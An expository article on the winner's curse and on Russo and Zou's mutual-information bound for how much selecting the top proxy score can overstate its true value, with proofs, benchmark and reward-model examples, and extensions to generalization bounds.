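# Mutual information as a limit on how far selection can exploit noise in a proxy score

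## Why the best-scoring option is usually overrated

When someone picks the highest-scoring of several options and the scores contain error, the winner's score is on average too high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse. It occurs in benchmark tables for language models, early-stage medical research, bidding for contracts, and the training of AI systems against a learned measure of quality. Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and dependence, suggests a way to limit the effect. If the choice depends only weakly on the errors, the winner's score should be only slightly too high on average.

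### Ten equally good options

Take $m$ options. Option $i$ has a true value $\mu_i$, which is the quantity the chooser cares about, and a proxy score $\phi_i$, which is the measured number by which the chooser compares options. The options might be language models, with $\mu_i$ the share of all realistic programming tasks that model $i$ can solve and $\phi_i$ the share it solved out of 500. The chooser looks at the scores and settles on one option, whose index is $T$. Because the scores depend on which data happened to come up, $T$ is random too. The overstatement is

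$$\mathbf{E}[\phi_T - \mu_T],$$

the expected proxy score of the chosen option minus its expected true value. The symbols come from Russo and Zou (2016), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, a paper about analysts who search a dataset and report whatever looks most interesting. The usual rule is to take the top score, but $T$ can stand for any rule at all, including a human hunch.

Now suppose ten options all have a true value of exactly 70, and the evaluation adds to each an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 3 points. Each option's score is unbiased, so it averages 70 over many repetitions of the evaluation. But the largest of ten standard normal draws averages 1.54, so the highest of the ten scores averages 70 + 1.54 × 3, or about 74.6. The 4.6 points of overstatement come entirely from selecting the highest score.

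Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, complained that decision analysts did not appreciate it, and proposed a Bayesian correction. They calculated that when the options are equally good, the best-scoring one is overrated by an average of 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.03 with four, so each further option adds less. Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces these figures in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*.

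The proof that the overstatement is never negative takes two lines. Let $T$ be the top scorer and let $k$ be the option that is truly best. Then

$$\phi_T - \mu_T \;\ge\; \phi_T - \mu_k \;\ge\; \phi_k - \mu_k.$$

The first step holds because no option has a higher true value than $k$, and the second because no option has a higher score than $T$. The right-hand side averages zero because $k$ does not depend on the scores and its score is unbiased. The argument does not require normality or independence.

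The older name, "the winner's curse", comes from auctions. Among firms bidding for a contract, the lowest bidder is likely to be the one that most underestimated its costs. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who worked on the same bias in decision trees independently of Smith and Winkler, remarks that the winner's curse and the optimizer's curse have a similar mathematical structure (Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*).

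### What makes the overstatement larger or smaller

Ten identical options are close to the worst case for overstatement. If one option is clearly better than the rest, it usually wins regardless of the noise, so selecting it adds little bias to its score. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values lie a fixed gap apart. Their 2006 paper gave incorrect figures for this case, which they corrected in Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. With a gap of one standard deviation of the noise, the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time, and the overstatement is still 0.54 standard deviations, compared with 0.22 in the original paper. With a gap of two standard deviations, the corrected figures are 92% and 0.21.

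Sharing errors across options also reduces the overstatement, because an error common to all options shifts every score equally and doesn't affect which one wins. Suppose two equally good options each score too high or too low by the same fixed amount, with equal chances. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high 75% of the time, and the winner's score is too high by half that amount on average. If the errors always agree, the winner's score is equally likely to be too high or too low, so the average overstatement is zero.

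In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined a snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks, in which two of the 173 entries tied for the lead at 79.2%. They resampled the tasks, re-ranked the models, and estimated that the leading score was 0.9 points too high. A single score near 79% on 500 independent tasks has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so the overstatement would have been nearly five points if all 173 models had been equally good and their errors independent. The estimate is smaller because most of the entries were never in contention and all of them were scored on the same tasks, so their errors were not independent.

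Still, 0.9 points is a lot for this field. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9. Xu and colleagues also ran a more direct check on 14 benchmarks by ranking the models on half of the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The winner's first score differed from its second by an average of 2.4 points, and their correction reduced that difference to 0.7.

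### A score that is too high, or a choice that is bad

Overestimating the winner's value and choosing a bad option are separate harms. In the example of the ten equal options, the winner's score is 4.6 points too high, but the chooser loses nothing because every option is worth 70. Gelman makes the same point about decision trees, noting that the curse makes the estimate too optimistic but the decision may be perfectly sound. If all the scores carry independent noise of the same size and shape, picking the top one is on average at least as good as picking at random.

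Loss of true value is a shortfall in $\mu_T$ compared with what a less selective procedure would have delivered. It can happen even when every score is unbiased, provided that some scores are noisier than others. Suppose an established option has a true value of 70 and an exact score, while nine newcomers each have a true value of 69 and a score with a standard deviation of 3. About 98 times in 100, one of the newcomers has the highest score, which averages around 73.5. Choosing that newcomer loses one point of true value, even though the chooser records an average gain of about three and a half points.

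Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, found both patterns in a working system. They ran GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a language model's instructions and returns the version with the best score on a validation set, and then measured the result on 600 items not used in the selection. With a validation set of only 16 items, GEPA's reported gain on a question-classification task was 38.8 points and the real gain was 19.2, so the score was badly inflated but the choice was still good. On grade-school mathematics problems, the reported gain was 6.2 points, but the returned program was 0.9 points worse than the one it replaced. That loss is small, but somebody deciding whether to deploy the new version mainly needs to know whether it is better or worse than the old one.

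### Noise and systematic error

Not every error in a score behaves like the random draws above. The test is to ask what would change if the evaluation were run again with fresh data. Write

$$\phi_i = \mu_i + b_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$, the noise, comes out differently each time and averages zero, and $b_i$, the systematic error, stays the same. Metrologists draw nearly the same line. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the component that varies unpredictably in replicate measurements. For the JCGM, systematic error is the component that stays constant or varies predictably.

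A model's score on a coding benchmark can be too high because of noise, if the benchmark happens to include many tasks of a kind the model handles well, or because of systematic error, if a weak automatic checker accepts its wrong solutions. Rescoring the winner $T$ on new tasks with the same checker reveals only the error due to noise. The new noise averages zero because $T$ was chosen before the new tasks were drawn, but the systematic error $b_T$ stays the same.

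The overstatement splits the same way, into $\mathbf{E}[b_T] + \mathbf{E}[\varepsilon_T]$. Russo and Zou use $\mu_i$ for the average score over repeated datasets, which is $\mu_i + b_i$ in the notation here. The two definitions agree when there is no systematic error; otherwise, Russo and Zou's results cover only the $\mathbf{E}[\varepsilon_T]$ part.

### Reward models

For AI training the most important proxy is the reward model, a model trained on human judgments to score outputs. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard recipe. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, since people find comparing answers much easier than writing an ideal one. The Bradley–Terry model then links these choices to a hidden score $r$: the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is

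$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

If A's score is one unit higher, A wins 73% of the time, and if it is two units higher, A wins 88% of the time. Developers usually take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that gives a single number, and adjust the model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change the result. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text on deep learning, warns against treating a reward model's scores as absolute measurements. Measuring overstatement in reward-model units therefore requires a baseline, such as the average score of outputs before selection.

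Separating a reward model's noise from its systematic error requires "fresh data", meaning new human comparisons and a newly trained reward model. A finished reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time, so re-running it would make all of its error look systematic. Errors that came from one annotator's slip, or from the particular pairs in the sample, would change with the new data, so they count as noise. If annotators in general prefer confident answers to correct ones, the second model would learn the same mistake, so that error is systematic.

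### Measuring dependence in nats and bits

To say that a choice depends "only weakly" on the noise, one needs a unit of dependence. Entropy comes first. It measures how uncertain a random quantity is:

$$H(T) = \sum_i P(T=i)\,\log\frac{1}{P(T=i)}.$$

Entropy is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If each of ten options is equally likely to win, $H(T)$ is $\log 10$, which is 2.30 nats or 3.32 bits. Identifying the winner with well-chosen yes-or-no questions would take 3.4 questions on average. If one option wins 90% of the time and the other nine split the rest equally, the entropy drops to 0.54 nats.

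Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the entropy of another, $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a witness who reports it correctly nine times in ten supplies 0.53 bits of information about it. Russo and Zou apply this to the choice $T$ and the full list of scores $\phi$, and call $I(T;\phi)$ the information usage. The true values and systematic errors are held fixed, so the scores vary only through noise. If the chooser always takes the top score, the scores determine $T$ and the information usage equals $H(T)$, which is 2.30 nats for the ten equal options and much less when there is a clear favourite. If the chooser picks an option before the evaluation, the information usage is zero.

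The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution $Q$ is from another, $P$:

$$D(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\log\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}.$$

Suppose a language model gives each of ten answers with probability one tenth, and after training gives only five of them, each with probability one fifth. Each of those five has become twice as likely, so the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new distribution from the old is $\log 2$, which is one bit or 0.69 nats. The divergence of the old distribution from the new is infinite, because the new model never gives the other five answers. Developers use the first of these divergences to limit how far training moves a model. Liu and colleagues explain that the usual training objective is the reward-model score minus a multiple of the KL divergence from a reference distribution, typically the model's outputs before this stage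 of training. Mutual information is also a KL divergence, averaged over the scores. It measures how far, on average, seeing the scores moves the probabilities of the possible choices.

The last ingredient is a limit on how wild the noise can be. A quantity $X$ with mean zero is sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma$ if

$$\mathbf{E}[e^{\lambda X}] \le e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2} \quad \text{for every } \lambda,$$

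which says that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Any quantity confined between 0 and 1 qualifies, once its mean is subtracted, with $\sigma = 1/2$. Averaging $n$ independent measurements divides $\sigma$ by $\sqrt{n}$, so a pass rate over 500 independent tasks has a parameter of at most 2.2 percentage points, whichever model is taking the test.

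The overstatement depends on how the option is chosen, as well as on $\sigma$ and the number of options. In the example with ten equal options, a chooser who names option 4 in advance gets an overstatement of zero, while one who takes the top score gets 4.6 points from the same noisy scores. Choosers who see only rounded scores, or some other statistic loosely related to the scores, fall between the two. These choosers differ in how much their choice depends on the noise, and Russo and Zou prove a bound on the noise part of the overstatement in terms of $\sigma$ and the information usage. The question is whether using little information about the noise limits how much a choice can exploit it.

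## The mutual-information bound and its proof

Russo and Zou proved that it does. Suppose the noise in every option's score is sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma$. Then

$$\bigl|\mathbf{E}[\phi_T - \mu_T]\bigr| \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,I(T;\phi)},$$

with the information usage $I(T;\phi)$ in nats. This is Proposition 3.1 of their paper. Assume for now that there is no systematic error, so that $\mu_i$ is the true value.

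The proposition holds for any rule, including one that is random or draws on data other than the scores, and the errors of different options can be correlated in any way. Because of the absolute value, the bound also covers a chooser who favors low scores and so understates the value of the pick. For the ten equal options with $\sigma = 3$ points, taking the top score uses 2.30 nats, so the bound is $3\sqrt{2 \times 2.30}$, or 6.4 points, compared with an actual overstatement of 4.6 points.

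Because the bound grows with the square root of the information usage, it rises fastest when that usage is small. One bit (0.69 nats) allows an overstatement of up to $1.18\sigma$, and a hundredth of a nat allows up to $0.14\sigma$. To halve the bound, a chooser has to cut the information usage to a quarter.

### The proof

The proof compares the real situation with an imaginary one in which the chooser picks $T$ by looking at an independent copy of the scores. There the overstatement is zero, because the choice is independent of the noise in the reported scores. The mutual information is the KL divergence between the distributions in the two situations, so if it is small, the real overstatement can't be far from zero. Hellström, Durisi and colleagues (2023), in their book-length survey *Generalization Bounds*, describe this as the general recipe for such results. One switches to a distribution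 that is easier to analyse, accounts for the switch with an information measure, and then uses the light tails of the noise.

Let

$$\Delta_i = \mathbf{E}[\phi_i \mid T=i] - \mu_i$$

be the average error in option $i$'s score in the runs where the chooser picks option $i$. The overstatement is the average of these quantities, weighted by how often each option wins: $\mathbf{E}[\phi_T-\mu_T] = \sum_i P(T=i)\,\Delta_i = \mathbf{E}[\Delta_T]$.

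Now write the mutual information as an average of KL divergences, one for each possible choice:

$$I(T;\phi) = \sum_i P(T=i)\; D\bigl(P_{\phi \mid T=i}\,\|\,P_{\phi}\bigr).$$

Each term measures how different the whole list of scores looks in the runs where $i$ wins, compared with all runs. Only one entry of that list matters for $\Delta_i$, namely $\phi_i$ itself. Throwing away the other entries can only make two distributions harder to tell apart, a fact known as the data-processing inequality, so

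$$I(T;\phi) \;\ge\; \sum_i P(T=i)\; D\bigl(P_{\phi_i \mid T=i}\,\|\,P_{\phi_i}\bigr).$$

The next step has to turn a divergence into a statement about averages. The tool is a variational formula due to Donsker and Varadhan. For any distributions $P$ and $Q$ and any function $X$ for which $\mathbf{E}_Q[e^X]$ is finite,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) \;\ge\; \mathbf{E}_P[X] - \log \mathbf{E}_Q[e^X].$$

Reweighting $Q$ by $e^X$ and rescaling it to sum to one gives a new distribution $Q'$. By the definition of KL divergence, $D(P\|Q) - D(P\|Q') = \mathbf{E}_P[X] - \log\mathbf{E}_Q[e^X]$. Since $D(P\|Q')$ is never negative, $D(P\|Q)$ is at least the right-hand side.

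Take $P$ to be the distribution of $\phi_i$ in the runs where $i$ wins, $Q$ its distribution over all runs, and $X = \lambda(\phi_i - \mu_i)$ for some number $\lambda$. The first term on the right becomes $\lambda\Delta_i$. The second is at most $\lambda^2\sigma^2/2$, which is exactly what the sub-Gaussian condition provides. Hence

$$D\bigl(P_{\phi_i \mid T=i}\,\|\,P_{\phi_i}\bigr) \;\ge\; \lambda\Delta_i - \frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

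This inequality holds for every $\lambda$, so we can choose the one that maximizes the right-hand side. The right-hand side is a downward parabola in $\lambda$ that peaks at $\lambda = \Delta_i/\sigma^2$, where it equals $\Delta_i^2/2\sigma^2$. Raising the mean of a score by $\Delta$ therefore requires at least $\Delta^2/2\sigma^2$ nats. Shifting a normal distribution upwards without changing its shape requires exactly this many.

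Averaging over the choices gives $I(T;\phi) \ge \mathbf{E}[\Delta_T^2]/2\sigma^2$. Finally, by Jensen's inequality the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so

$$\bigl|\mathbf{E}[\Delta_T]\bigr| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbf{E}[\Delta_T^2]} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,I(T;\phi)},$$

which completes the proof.

For the ten equal options, the choice of winner carries 2.30 nats about the full list of scores. Dropping the nine losing scores leaves 1.40 nats, because much of what we learn from "option 4 won" is that the others came out lower. The parabola then gives a lower bound of 1.18 on those 1.40 nats, and Jensen's inequality doesn't loosen the bound, since all ten $\Delta_i$ are equal.

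Jiao, Han and Weissman (2016), in *Dependence Measures Bounding the Exploration Bias for General Measurements*, give a more compact version and, by changing the measure of dependence, carry the argument over to heavy-tailed noise. They keep one $\lambda$ for all options and average first, which gives

$$\mathbf{E}[\phi_T-\mu_T] \;\le\; \frac{I(T;\phi)}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{2}$$

for every positive $\lambda$. Choosing $\lambda = \sqrt{2I(T;\phi)}/\sigma$ yields the same bound. This form makes it easy to compare with the textbook argument for the largest of $m$ errors, which ends with the same expression except that $\log m$ stands where the mutual information is. The textbook argument charges every chooser for all $m$ options, whether or not the choice really depends on their noise. Russo and Zou's charges only for the dependence that is there.

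### From no information to all of it

A chooser who names an option before the evaluation uses 0 nats, so the bound implies that the overstatement is exactly zero. The same is true of an analyst who splits the data into two independent parts, searches one part freely, and scores her pick on the other.

At the other extreme, the chooser always picks the top score among $m$ equally good options with independent normal errors. By symmetry, each option is equally likely to be chosen, so the information usage is $\log m$ and the bound is $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$. The bound and the actual overstatement, in units of $\sigma$, are as follows.

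| Number of options | Information usage (nats) | Bound | Actual overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 2.15 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 3.03 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 3.72 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 5.26 | 4.86 |

The gap closes slowly as $m$ grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on best-of-n sampling, uses the classical result that the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws is at most $\sqrt{2\log N}$, and that the difference tends to zero as $N$ grows. So for large $m$, no bound that depends only on $\sigma$ and the information usage could be noticeably tighter here.

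The slow growth in the table depends on the noise having light tails. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) gives the worst case when only the variances are known. If $m$ options have independent errors with total variance $V$, the expected largest error is at most $\sqrt{(m-1)/2m}\,\sqrt{V}$, and some noise distributions reach that limit. If each option has variance $\sigma^2$, the limit is $2.12\sigma$ for ten options, slightly tighter than the information bound. For a thousand options it is $22\sigma$, while the information bound is $3.7\sigma$.

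Between the extremes, suppose the chooser ranks $m$ equally good options by score and picks one at random from the top $m_0$. Over many repetitions each option is still equally likely to be the pick, so $H(T) = \log m$. But someone who knows all the scores still can't tell which of the $m_0$ leaders the chooser took, so $H(T\mid\phi) = \log m_0$. The information usage is the difference,

$$I(T;\phi) = \log m - \log m_0 = \log\frac{m}{m_0},$$

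and the overstatement is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(m/m_0)}$. A random pick from the top 10 of 100 therefore uses 2.30 nats, as much as taking the best of ten, and has the same bound of $2.15\sigma$.

Russo and Zou show that this bound, too, becomes tight as $m/m_0$ grows. If we split the 100 options at random into ten groups of ten and take the highest scorer from each, those ten can't have a higher average score than the overall top ten. Each is the best of ten, so their average error is $1.54\sigma$. A random pick from the top ten is therefore overstated on average by between $1.54\sigma$ and $2.15\sigma$, and the actual figure is about $1.73\sigma$.

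### Why a clear favourite lowers the information usage

When one option is clearly better, we can predict the choice well without knowing the noise, so learning the noise adds little information about it. The chooser's rule is the same, but the entropy $H(T)$ of the choice is lower, and the information usage can't exceed that entropy.

Russo and Zou simulated this with 1,000 options. One had a true value of $\mu$, the other 999 had a true value of zero, and all scores had normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. They raised $\mu$ from 1 to 4 and ran the selection 1,000 times at each setting. They found that the entropy, the bound and the actual overstatement all fell as $\mu$ rose.

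The better option needs a large lead before the information usage and the overstatement fall much. At $\mu = 1$, by direct calculation, it is selected less than 2% of the time, because the highest score among the other 999 options is usually above 3. The information usage stays at 6.9 nats and the overstatement at 3.2. At $\mu = 4$, the better option is selected 76% of the time, the information usage is 2.2 nats, the bound is 2.1 and the overstatement is 1.1. Most of those 2.2 nats come from the remaining 24% of runs, in which any of the other 999 may be selected.

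*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing the best treatment in randomized experiments, reports the same pattern in simulations. The bias was largest for near-ties, small samples and noisy outcomes, and it shrank as the gap between treatments or the sample size grew. When one treatment was clearly ahead, correcting for selection was typically unnecessary, and the uncorrected estimate often had the smaller mean squared error.

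Information usage depends on the situation, unlike older measures of how far a search can overfit, which depend only on the number of options or the flexibility of the procedure. But computing $I(T;\phi)$ exactly requires knowing the true values. Without them, a chooser can use $\log m$, which is always an upper limit.

### Averages of many observations

Most scores are averages over test items, patients or annotators. Let $\phi_i$ be the average of $n$ independent observations, each with sub-Gaussian noise of parameter $\sigma$. For independent quantities, the expectation of the product is the product of the expectations, so

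$$\mathbf{E}\bigl[e^{\lambda(\phi_i-\mu_i)}\bigr] \;\le\; \Bigl(e^{(\lambda/n)^2\sigma^2/2}\Bigr)^n = e^{\lambda^2(\sigma^2/n)/2}.$$

The average is therefore sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, and Proposition 3.1 becomes

$$\bigl|\mathbf{E}[\phi_T-\mu_T]\bigr| \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\,I(T;\phi)}{n}}.$$

The bound depends on the information used per observation. If each item is scored between 0 and 1, then $\sigma$ is at most 1/2 and the bound is $\sqrt{I/2n}$. About 34,500 items are enough to keep the overstatement below one percentage point when picking from 1,000 options. A million options require about 69,000 items, only twice as many.

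Viakhirev and colleagues collected data that can be used to check the bound. They ran a 7-billion-parameter language model in eight configurations, which differed in sampling temperature, the number of worked examples in the prompt and whether the model reasoned step by step. In one design, each configuration answered its own 8 questions, drawn from a pool of 4,000 questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Over 20,000 repetitions, the winner's score was on average 21.4 points above its accuracy on the whole pool. With $n = 8$ and mutual information of at most $\log 8$ nats, the bound is 36 points. In the other design, all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, and the overstatement was 3.5 points against a bound of 12.7. The bound fell by a factor of $\sqrt{8}$ because each configuration answered eight times as many questions. The overstatement fell further, about sixfold, because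 errors on shared questions partly cancel when the configurations are compared.

If some options have noisier scores than others, the bound still holds once we replace $\sigma^2$ by its average over the options the chooser picks. This average excludes options that are never picked, however noisy their scores are.

### Learning algorithms as choosers

A program that learns from data is also making a selection. It chooses among the possible settings of its parameters, using performance on the training data as its proxy. Xu and Raginsky (2017) used this parallel in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* to turn Russo and Zou's result into a theorem about machine learning.

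Let $S$ be a training set of $n$ independent examples and $W$ the hypothesis (a particular predictor, say) that the algorithm produces from it. The training loss $L_S(W)$ is the average loss on the $n$ examples, and the population loss $L_\mu(W)$ is the expected loss on a new example. Here low numbers are good, so overfitting makes the training loss too low instead of making a score too high. If the loss of every fixed hypothesis is sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma$, then

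$$\bigl|\mathbf{E}[L_\mu(W) - L_S(W)]\bigr| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\,I(S;W)}.$$

The left-hand side is the expected generalization error. The proof applies the variational formula once, comparing the pair $(S,W)$ with copies of $S$ and $W$ that are independent of each other. For these copies, the expected training loss equals the expected population loss because the copy of $W$, like a choice made in advance, does not depend on the data used to score it.

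Russo and Zou assumed a finite list of options, but Xu and Raginsky's argument also works for uncountably many, as when parameters are real numbers. Xu and Raginsky also replaced the information about the scores with the information about the whole dataset, $I(S;W)$. This is often much easier to calculate, but it is never smaller, because the scores are computed from the data, so their bound can be weaker. Suppose an analyst has normally distributed measurements of many biological markers and reports the average of whichever marker varied most in the sample. Her choice depends heavily on the data, so Xu and Raginsky's bound is positive. But for normal data the sample average and sample variance are independent, so her choice carries no information about the averages, and Russo and Zou's bound correctly gives zero.

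Hellström and colleagues point out that the guarantee improves with more data only if the information that the hypothesis carries about the training set grows more slowly than $n$. An algorithm that picks from $k$ hypotheses meets this condition easily, since that information never exceeds $\log k$ nats.

The survey traces the core of the approach to work by Shawe-Taylor and Williamson in 1997 and by McAllester in 1998, which began the field of PAC-Bayesian bounds. The 2017 theorem has since become a standard starting point. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019) replaced the information about the whole training set with the information about each single example, and *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (2026) still uses the original theorem as the baseline to improve on. *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization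 Errors* (Wu, Manton and colleagues, 2023) notes that when the task is to estimate the mean of a normal distribution, the true error shrinks like $1/n$, but even the single-example bound shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{n}$.

### The size of the error, in either direction

Reported scores can be inaccurate even when the average overstatement is zero. Suppose a chooser tosses a coin and takes the highest-scoring of the ten equal options on heads and the lowest-scoring on tails. The errors average zero, but the reported score is typically 4.6 points off.

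Russo and Zou's Proposition 3.2 deals with this. Write $\delta$ for the error $\phi_T-\mu_T$ in the reported score, and $I$ for the information usage. The proposition limits both the average size of the error and its average square:

$$\mathbf{E}|\delta| \;\le\; \bigl(1 + 36\sqrt{2I}\bigr)\,\sigma, \qquad \mathbf{E}[\delta^2] \;\le\; (1.25 + 10\,I)\,\sigma^2.$$

The bound includes terms without $I$ because even an unselected score is off by about $\sigma$. The proof applies the earlier argument to a new set of scores, the absolute errors $|\phi_i-\mu_i|$ with their means subtracted. These are also sub-Gaussian, but with a much larger parameter, which is the source of the 36.

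With that constant, the bound for the coin-tossing chooser is nearly 200 points. Xu and Raginsky found a far better one:

$$\mathbf{E}|\phi_T-\mu_T| \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\bigl(I(T;\phi)+\log 2\bigr)}.$$

The extra $\log 2$ accounts for the sign of the error. Suppose each option has two entries, its error and the negative of its error, and the chooser takes the positive entry of the option she selects. This second choice adds at most one bit, or $\log 2$ nats, to the information usage, and Proposition 3.1 then applies to the doubled list. The coin-tossing chooser uses $\log 5$ nats, so the new bound is $3\sqrt{2\log 10}$, or 6.4 points.

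Proposition 3.3 provides a limit from below. Suppose the scores are independent normal variables with variance 1 and any true values whatever, and the chooser takes the top score. Then

$$\tfrac{1}{8}H(T) - 2.5 \;\le\; \mathbf{E}[(\phi_T-\mu_T)^2] \;\le\; 10\,H(T) + 1.5.$$

So high information usage guarantees a large squared error, as well as permitting one, because an unlikely winner must have had a large error. Suppose one option always scores $x$ and another has a true value of zero. The second wins only if its error exceeds $x$, and for large $x$ the logarithm of one over that probability is close to $x^2/2$. At $x = 10$, the logarithm is 53 and $x^2/2$ is 50. An event with many nats of surprise therefore also has a large squared error, and entropy is the expected value of that surprise.

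The constants in Proposition 3.3 are too crude for everyday numbers. The left-hand side is positive only when the entropy exceeds 20 nats, which corresponds to almost half a billion equally likely winners. The result shows how the error scales with the entropy, but only for top-score selection with normal noise. The paper's supplement has similar lower bounds for choosing at random among the options above a high threshold.

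These results all describe averages over many repetitions, but someone who runs a single evaluation may want a guarantee for that one. Xu and Raginsky provide one. Suppose a tester wants the reported accuracy to be within 5 points of the truth with 95% probability. For an option fixed in advance, 738 test items are enough. For a choice that uses 2.30 nats, their theorem requires about 39,800. If there are only ten options, the tester needs fewer items by requiring all ten reported accuracies to be within 5 points at once, which takes about 1,200.

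### An accurate score is not a good choice

Proposition 3.1 bounds the expected overstatement but does not show that the chosen option is good. For example, someone who always picks the first option on the list uses no information about the noise and gets an unbiased score, however bad that option is.

What the proposition does offer is a way to read a high score. Rearranged, it gives

$$\mathbf{E}[\mu_T] \;\ge\; \mathbf{E}[\phi_T] - \sigma\sqrt{2\,I(T;\phi)},$$

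so the true value of the pick is high on average if the average score is high and the information usage is low. The two pull against each other. Xu and Raginsky make the same point about learning, where the expected population loss is the sum of the expected training loss and the expected generalization error. An algorithm that ignores its data brings the second term to zero and usually leaves the first one large. In general no algorithm can minimize both at once.

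For a chooser who takes the top score, a little more follows. Let $k$ be the option that is truly best. The winning score is never below $\phi_k$, which averages $\mu_k$, and therefore

$$\mu_k - \mathbf{E}[\mu_T] \;\le\; \mathbf{E}[\phi_T-\mu_T] \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,I(T;\phi)}.$$

The bound on the overstatement therefore also limits how much true value the chooser loses by not knowing which option is best. With ten options and noise of 3 points, the average loss is at most 6.4 points. The loss is measured against the best option on the list, so if all ten are poor, the winner will be poor too.

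## When the bound is loose, infinite or inapplicable

Proposition 3.1 is useful only if mutual information fairly measures how far the choice exploits the noise and the noise has light tails. Neither condition always holds.

### Information that does no harm

Suppose eleven options have independent errors, and the chooser uses option 1's score only to pick among the other ten. She takes option 2 if the score falls in the lowest tenth of its distribution, option 3 if it falls in the next tenth, and so on. The scores determine her choice, which is equally likely to be any of the ten, so the information usage is $\log 10$, or 2.30 nats, and the bound allows an overstatement of $2.15\sigma$. The actual overstatement is zero, because option 1's score is independent of the error in the score she reports. Russo and Zou describe this case in a remark after their proof. With $m$ options, the usage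 grows like $\log m$ while the overstatement stays at zero.

The slack enters at the data-processing step, where the proof discards every score except the winner's. Russo and Zou suggest that in such cases one can work directly with what remains after that step,

$$J = \sum_i P(T=i)\; D\bigl(P_{\phi_i \mid T=i}\,\|\,P_{\phi_i}\bigr).$$

The rest of the proof is unchanged and gives a bound of $\sigma\sqrt{2J}$. In the example with eleven options, $J$ is zero. For the ten equal options with 3 points of noise, $J$ is 1.40 nats, which lowers the bound from 6.4 points to 5.0. The actual overstatement is 4.6 points. But $J$ is usually harder to calculate, whereas $I(T;\phi)$ has simple upper limits such as $\log m$.

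### Infinite information

Those upper limits disappear when the choice is a real number. Suppose a program accepts every answer whose reward-model score is above a cutoff, and all correct answers score above some unknown level and all wrong ones below it. The program is given 1,000 labelled answers and sets the cutoff at the lowest score of any correct one. Its only mistakes are rejecting new correct answers that score between the unknown level and the cutoff, which make up about 0.1% of new answers. But the cutoff matches one training score to every decimal place. Each further decimal place adds about 2.30 nats, so the mutual information between the cutoff and the training data is infinite, and Xu and Raginsky's bound gives no guarantee.

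Infinite mutual information is common. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, point out that even the average of normally distributed measurements has infinite mutual information with the data. Randomizing the choice does not always make it finite. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, consider a chooser who takes the best direction on a circle one time in 400 and a random direction otherwise. The average gain over a random direction is only 0.009, but the mutual information is still infinite because the data give a positive probability to one exact direction that would otherwise have probability zero.

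Steinke and Zakynthinou's repair is to ask how well someone could pick the training data out of a line-up, instead of how much of it she could reconstruct. Draw $n$ pairs of data points and toss a fair coin for each pair to decide which point goes into the training set. The other point, the "ghost", exists only in the analysis. Write $\tilde Z$ for all $2n$ points, $S$ for the coin tosses and $W$ for the program's output. The conditional mutual information is

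$$\mathrm{CMI} = I(W; S \mid \tilde Z),$$

the information that the output gives about the coin tosses to someone who already knows all the points. Each toss holds one bit, so the total never exceeds $n$ bits. A program that reveals one training point exactly and nothing about the others uses one bit.

For losses between 0 and 1, the new bound is

$$\bigl|\mathbf{E}[\text{population loss} - \text{training loss}]\bigr| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{CMI}}{n}}.$$

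The ghosts are fresh data, so the expected loss on them equals the population loss. The generalization error is then the average over the pairs of the difference between the two losses, with a sign that depends on the coin. The signs cancel if the output carries no information about the coins, and otherwise the variational formula limits the imbalance as before. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so the average has a sub-Gaussian parameter of at most $1/\sqrt{n}$.

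The cutoff in the example depends on one of 2,000 points, so its conditional mutual information is at most $\log 2000$, or 7.6 nats, and the bound is 12.3 percentage points. Steinke and Zakynthinou also prove a sharper bound of $3\,\mathrm{CMI}/n$ on the expected population loss of programs that make no errors on their training data. Here that is 2.3%, still more than twenty times the actual loss.

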